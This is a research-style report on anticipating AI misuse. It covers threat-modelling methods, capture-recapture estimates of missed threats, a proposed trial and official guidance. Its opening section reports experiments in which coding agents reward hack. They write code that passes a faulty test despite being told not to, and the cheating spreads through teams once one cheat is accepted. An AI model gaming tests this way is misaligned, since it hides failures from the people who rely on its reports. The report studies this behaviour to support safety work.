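Researchers can also put AI agents in a situation and record what they do instead of guessing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents to report any task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to pass a particular test. In many experiments, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the system had accepted it.

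The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' work all honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing no earlier work | 32% |

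Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Someone playing a coding agent might have predicted part of this. Vaid expected agents to copy accepted cheats because people tend to break rules when they see others do so with approval, and the experiments confirmed it. The details would have been much harder to guess. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading one sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Only four of 68 agents in teams cheated when they had neither that sentence nor any earlier work to read. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A human player could not have known which model to imitate.

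A hazard analysis would probably have raised the possibility that the automatic check would accept bad work, but it wouldn't have shown how many other agents would copy that work, or that rejecting it would provide only partial protection. The experiments also show that a warning is more likely to work when the system hasn't already accepted the cheat. After an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one that the system had accepted.

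Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Experiments also require a system that already exists, so they can't test the superintelligence Adler played. And researchers have to think of a situation before they can test it. Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have seen 7% of agents cheat and had no reason to expect 94%.

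## How can the methods be combined and their blind spots measured?

An organisation that uses several methods will probably find more problems than one that uses a single method, if only because its people spend longer looking. But even after using personas, a checklist and a premortem, it won't know how many problems it has missed. A technique from wildlife biology can give a rough estimate of that number, as long as the teams work separately. The Software Engineering Institute has tried to combine threat-finding methods, but in its procedure everyone works together and produces only one list.

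### One procedure from three methods

The institute's comparison of STRIDE, Security Cards and personas had no clear winner, so its researchers tried to combine the strengths of all three. They couldn't run the methods one after another because, according to Carnegie Mellon University, each requires different inputs and produces different outputs. Their hybrid method has five steps.

1. **Preparation.** The team agrees on definitions, a business goal and what it needs to protect, and collects whatever documents it can.
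2. **Brainstorming with cards.** Buyers or users of the system, its engineers and security specialists use the Security Cards to write down what an attack could damage, who might attack and how, without rejecting ideas that seem unlikely. For each kind of attack, they check that at least one of their invented attackers could carry it out.
3. **Pruning.** The team drops attackers who are unlikely or have no realistic way to attack, and writes misuse cases for the rest.
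4. **Writing out threats.** For each threat, the team records the attacker, purpose, target, action, result, severity and type.
5. **Formal risk assessment.** The team feeds these records into a separate method for assessing risk.

For the furniture shop's chatbot, the second step would put someone who deals with customers in a room with the engineers. That person might know how the shop words its payment reminders, and this wording makes Dana's fraud convincing. In the fourth step, they would record Dana as the attacker, money as her purpose, customers' payments as the target and a false bill from the shop's own address as the action.

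Pruning is the riskiest step. The aviation analysts considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but judged it unlikely, so a team following this procedure could have dropped it. Pruning also removes accidents, because they have no attacker. Mead suggests counting the ideas a team drops and comparing them with a reference list to see whether any were real threats. Keeping the dropped ideas takes almost no effort, and the team can check them again after the product's release.

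The hybrid also uses little of STRIDE. Its published steps don't require the team to examine every element of a diagram, and they use STRIDE's categories mainly to label threats the team has already found. The team could therefore skip the dull components that a checklist would make it examine.

The first trial didn't show whether the combination works. *Threat Modeling for Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems* (Shevchenko, Frye and Woody, 2018) calls the trial's results inconclusive and rates the method's maturity as low. It cites the institute's own blog post, which reports that the researchers applied the method to one of their standard scenarios but gives no results. For complex systems such as railways and power plants, the paper recommends a different combination, built around the seven-stage method PASTA. According to Mead, a real, medium-sized project later used a version of the hybrid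 tailored to its managers' interests, but the researchers couldn't draw general conclusions from that either.

### Counting the threats that nobody listed

A biologist can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching 30, marking them and putting them back. If she later catches 24 fish and 12 have marks, the marked fish probably make up about half of the population, so the lake holds about 60. This method is called capture-recapture. Researchers brought it to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults reviewers had missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

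The same calculation works for two teams that list threats separately. If the first team lists *n*₁ threats, the second lists *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

| | On the second team's list | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first team's list | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not on it | 12 | About 18 | About 30 |
| Total | 24 | About 36 | About 60 |

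The teams found 42 different threats between them, so about 18 remain, as the table shows. The first team found half of the threats on the second team's list, so it presumably also found half of those the second team missed. It found 18 threats that the second team missed, which leaves about 18 that neither team found.

With small numbers, this formula can be biased, and it fails if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives 31 × 25 / 13 − 1, or about 59. El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of the method in simulated code inspections, and Chapman's worked best (*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, 1999). Using its estimates to decide whether to inspect again led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

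The estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42 to 75 threats in total, so the teams could have missed from none to about 33. This interval accounts only for chance and could be wrong if the method's assumptions don't hold.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The calculation assumes that the two teams' lists are independent, meaning that a threat on one list is no more or less likely than any other threat to be on the other. It also assumes that no threat is much harder to find than the rest. But real teams often have the same training, read the same news and overlook the same things.

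Suppose the chatbot has 100 threats, but 40 of them depend on a trick that nobody on either team has heard of. Of the other 60, the first team finds half and the second finds 40%, independently. Their lists will contain 30 and 24 threats, with 12 in common, as before. The formula again gives 60, but the teams have now missed 58 threats instead of 18, and they can't tell from the two lists which case they are in.

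Threats that are merely hard to find also cause this problem. Suppose each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 40 easy threats and a 10% chance of finding each of 40 hard ones. Each team will list about 28 threats, and about 15 will be on both lists. The estimated total will be about 53, although there are 80. The estimate is too low because both teams tend to find the same easy threats, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

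Tests on inspections bear this out. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995)

 reports that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. The same paper proposes a correction based on past experience, which improved the estimates. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimate is substantial. El-Emam and Laitenberger's more favourable result doesn't contradict this, because a rough estimate can still be good enough for deciding whether to look again.

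Listing threats that aren't real can instead make the estimate too high. If six of the first team's 30 threats and four of the second team's 24 aren't real, but all 12 shared ones are, the correct calculation is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40, not 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which is about tracing links in a computer-checked proof, shows that the estimate is twice the true number if one list is complete and only half of the items on the other are correct.

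The estimate depends just as much on which threats are counted as matches. Two teams may describe the same fraud in different words, and someone has to decide whether it is one threat or two. In the example, a strict judge who finds nine matches would estimate 80 threats, while a lenient one who finds 16 would estimate 45.

People have begun to use the method for AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, using synthetic data. The paper also cites a project that estimates how much language models miss when they audit websites' security. Audits by copies of one model would be especially likely to share blind spots.

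### Choosing the teams

If two teams with the same task produce valid lists that share little, they have probably missed a lot. Nearly identical lists are harder to interpret, because the teams may have found almost everything or may just think alike. The drone study suggests that giving teams different characters may not be enough to make them independent.

Differences in knowledge should help more. One team could consist of the product's engineers, another of fraud investigators, and a third of people who support victims of online abuse, a group missing from the 2017 Oxford workshop. But every team should search for the same range of threats. If one team looks only for fraud and another only for software flaws, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

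With four or more teams, an organisation can also compare the estimates from different pairs of teams. If the estimated total is 60 threats when two teams of engineers are paired, but 90 when engineers are paired with fraud investigators, the engineers probably share blind spots. The estimate of 90 could also be too low, because all the teams may be unaware of the same trick.

### A trial that would answer the question

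Capture-recapture estimates how many threats the teams missed, but it doesn't show which method best helps people anticipate real incidents. A group of AI developers could test that with a randomised trial.

1. **Assign teams at random.** Organisers recruit everyone from the same pool, form teams of three with a similar mix of experience, and randomly assign each team to role-play, a checklist or expert elicitation.
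2. **Give them equal time.** Every team gets the same briefing on an unreleased product and one working day. Role-play teams act out attacks, with one member playing the company. Checklist teams go through the product part by part. Elicitation teams list threats with probabilities and revise them by the Delphi method.
3. **Ask for the same kind of answer.** Each team ranks its predictions and makes each one specific enough to score.
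4. **Seal the lists.** Before release, an outside body stores the dated lists and publishes a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that would reveal any later change.
5. **Fix the matching rules.** The organisers decide, for instance, that a prediction counts if it gets both the tactic and the goal right, and publish examples of near misses.
6. **Score the lists.** A year after release, judges who don't know which method produced each list compare it with the recorded incidents and calculate recall and precision.

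Sealing the lists creates an ethical problem, because a developer shouldn't release a product while an outside body holds a warning of serious harm. An independent reviewer could pass the most dangerous predictions to the developer and record every repair. Judges would then count blocked attempts as incidents, so that a team wouldn't lose credit for a prediction because the developer acted on it.

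The trial would need many kinds of incident as well as many teams. Suppose recall has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between teams, and the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 40 points between kinds of incident. The gap could vary that much because role-play might be much better at finding frauds like Dana's and much worse at finding missing logs. The table shows the smallest average gap between two methods that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

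| Teams per method | Kinds of incident | Detectable gap in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 25 points |
| 36 | 100 | 15 points |
| 72 | 100 | 13 points |
| 36 | 250 | 12 points |
| 72 | 250 | 10 points |

Both standard deviations are guesses that a pilot study should replace, but the pattern is likely to hold. A trial with only 25 kinds of incident couldn't reliably detect a gap of less than about 22 points, however many teams it used. A sensible first trial might therefore use four products with about 25 kinds of incident each, and nine teams per method for each product, for a total of 108 teams and 324 people. At eight hours per person, it would take about 2,600 hours, slightly less than the maximum of 2,880 that RAND allowed its original 12 teams combined.

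Incident data would be harder to get than volunteers. Marchal and colleagues found only 12 tactics in news about the whole industry, so the press can't supply 25 kinds of incident for one product. Developers would have to give the judges their own records of abuse, including blocked attempts, with the date, the method, the apparent goal and how staff discovered it. Capture-recapture could roughly estimate how many incidents are missing from both these records and the news. The estimate would probably be too low, because journalists learn about many cases from the companies.

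A year is also too short to observe many rare disasters, so the trial would mostly measure how well each method anticipates common misuse. The outside body could keep the lists and score them again after three years.

### What official guidance asks for

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) comes close to asking developers to score their predictions. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote this draft as voluntary guidance on deliberate misuse, not accidents. It recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task and what harm could follow. Developers then estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

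The institute recommends basing the profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and doesn't choose between role-play and checklists. It recommends using red teams later, to test whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards. It advises developers to compare the red team's skills, time and resources with a real attacker's, and to make the task easier if the team has less of these. It acknowledges that imitating attackers accurately is difficult and sometimes too dangerous or unethical.

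The institute lists documents that could show a developer has assessed its risks, including a comparison of past predictions with the actual impact of similar models already in use. But it suggests this comparison only "when and if relevant and accessible", and doesn't ask developers to seal their predictions, fix matching rules or calculate a score. This wording comes from the second public draft, so a later version could differ. The draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

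More recent American guidance concentrates on what to do when something goes wrong. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but not checking earlier predictions. Better incident records would make such checks easier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists sharing information about incidents as future work.

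The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to developers of models that could pose "systemic risk". Signatories recognise that they need to assess these risks in several steps, with evaluations throughout a model's life, and keep checking whether their safeguards work. CSET described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models against foreseeable harms.

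The code doesn't appear to require developers to score their predictions either. It does require them to update their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they manage risk, and they could score their predictions then. A template by METR (2025), based partly on the code, has sections on what should trigger a reassessment of the framework and what the reassessment should contain. A developer could use the reassessment to list the misuse it predicted a year earlier and mark what has happened since.

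If regulators made such scores compulsory, developers would have an incentive to make vague predictions that are easy to get right. Having someone else set the rules for what counts as a match would help prevent this. Regulators would also need to publish recall and precision together, because developers could raise recall by listing everything they can think of, or precision by listing only misuse that is already common.
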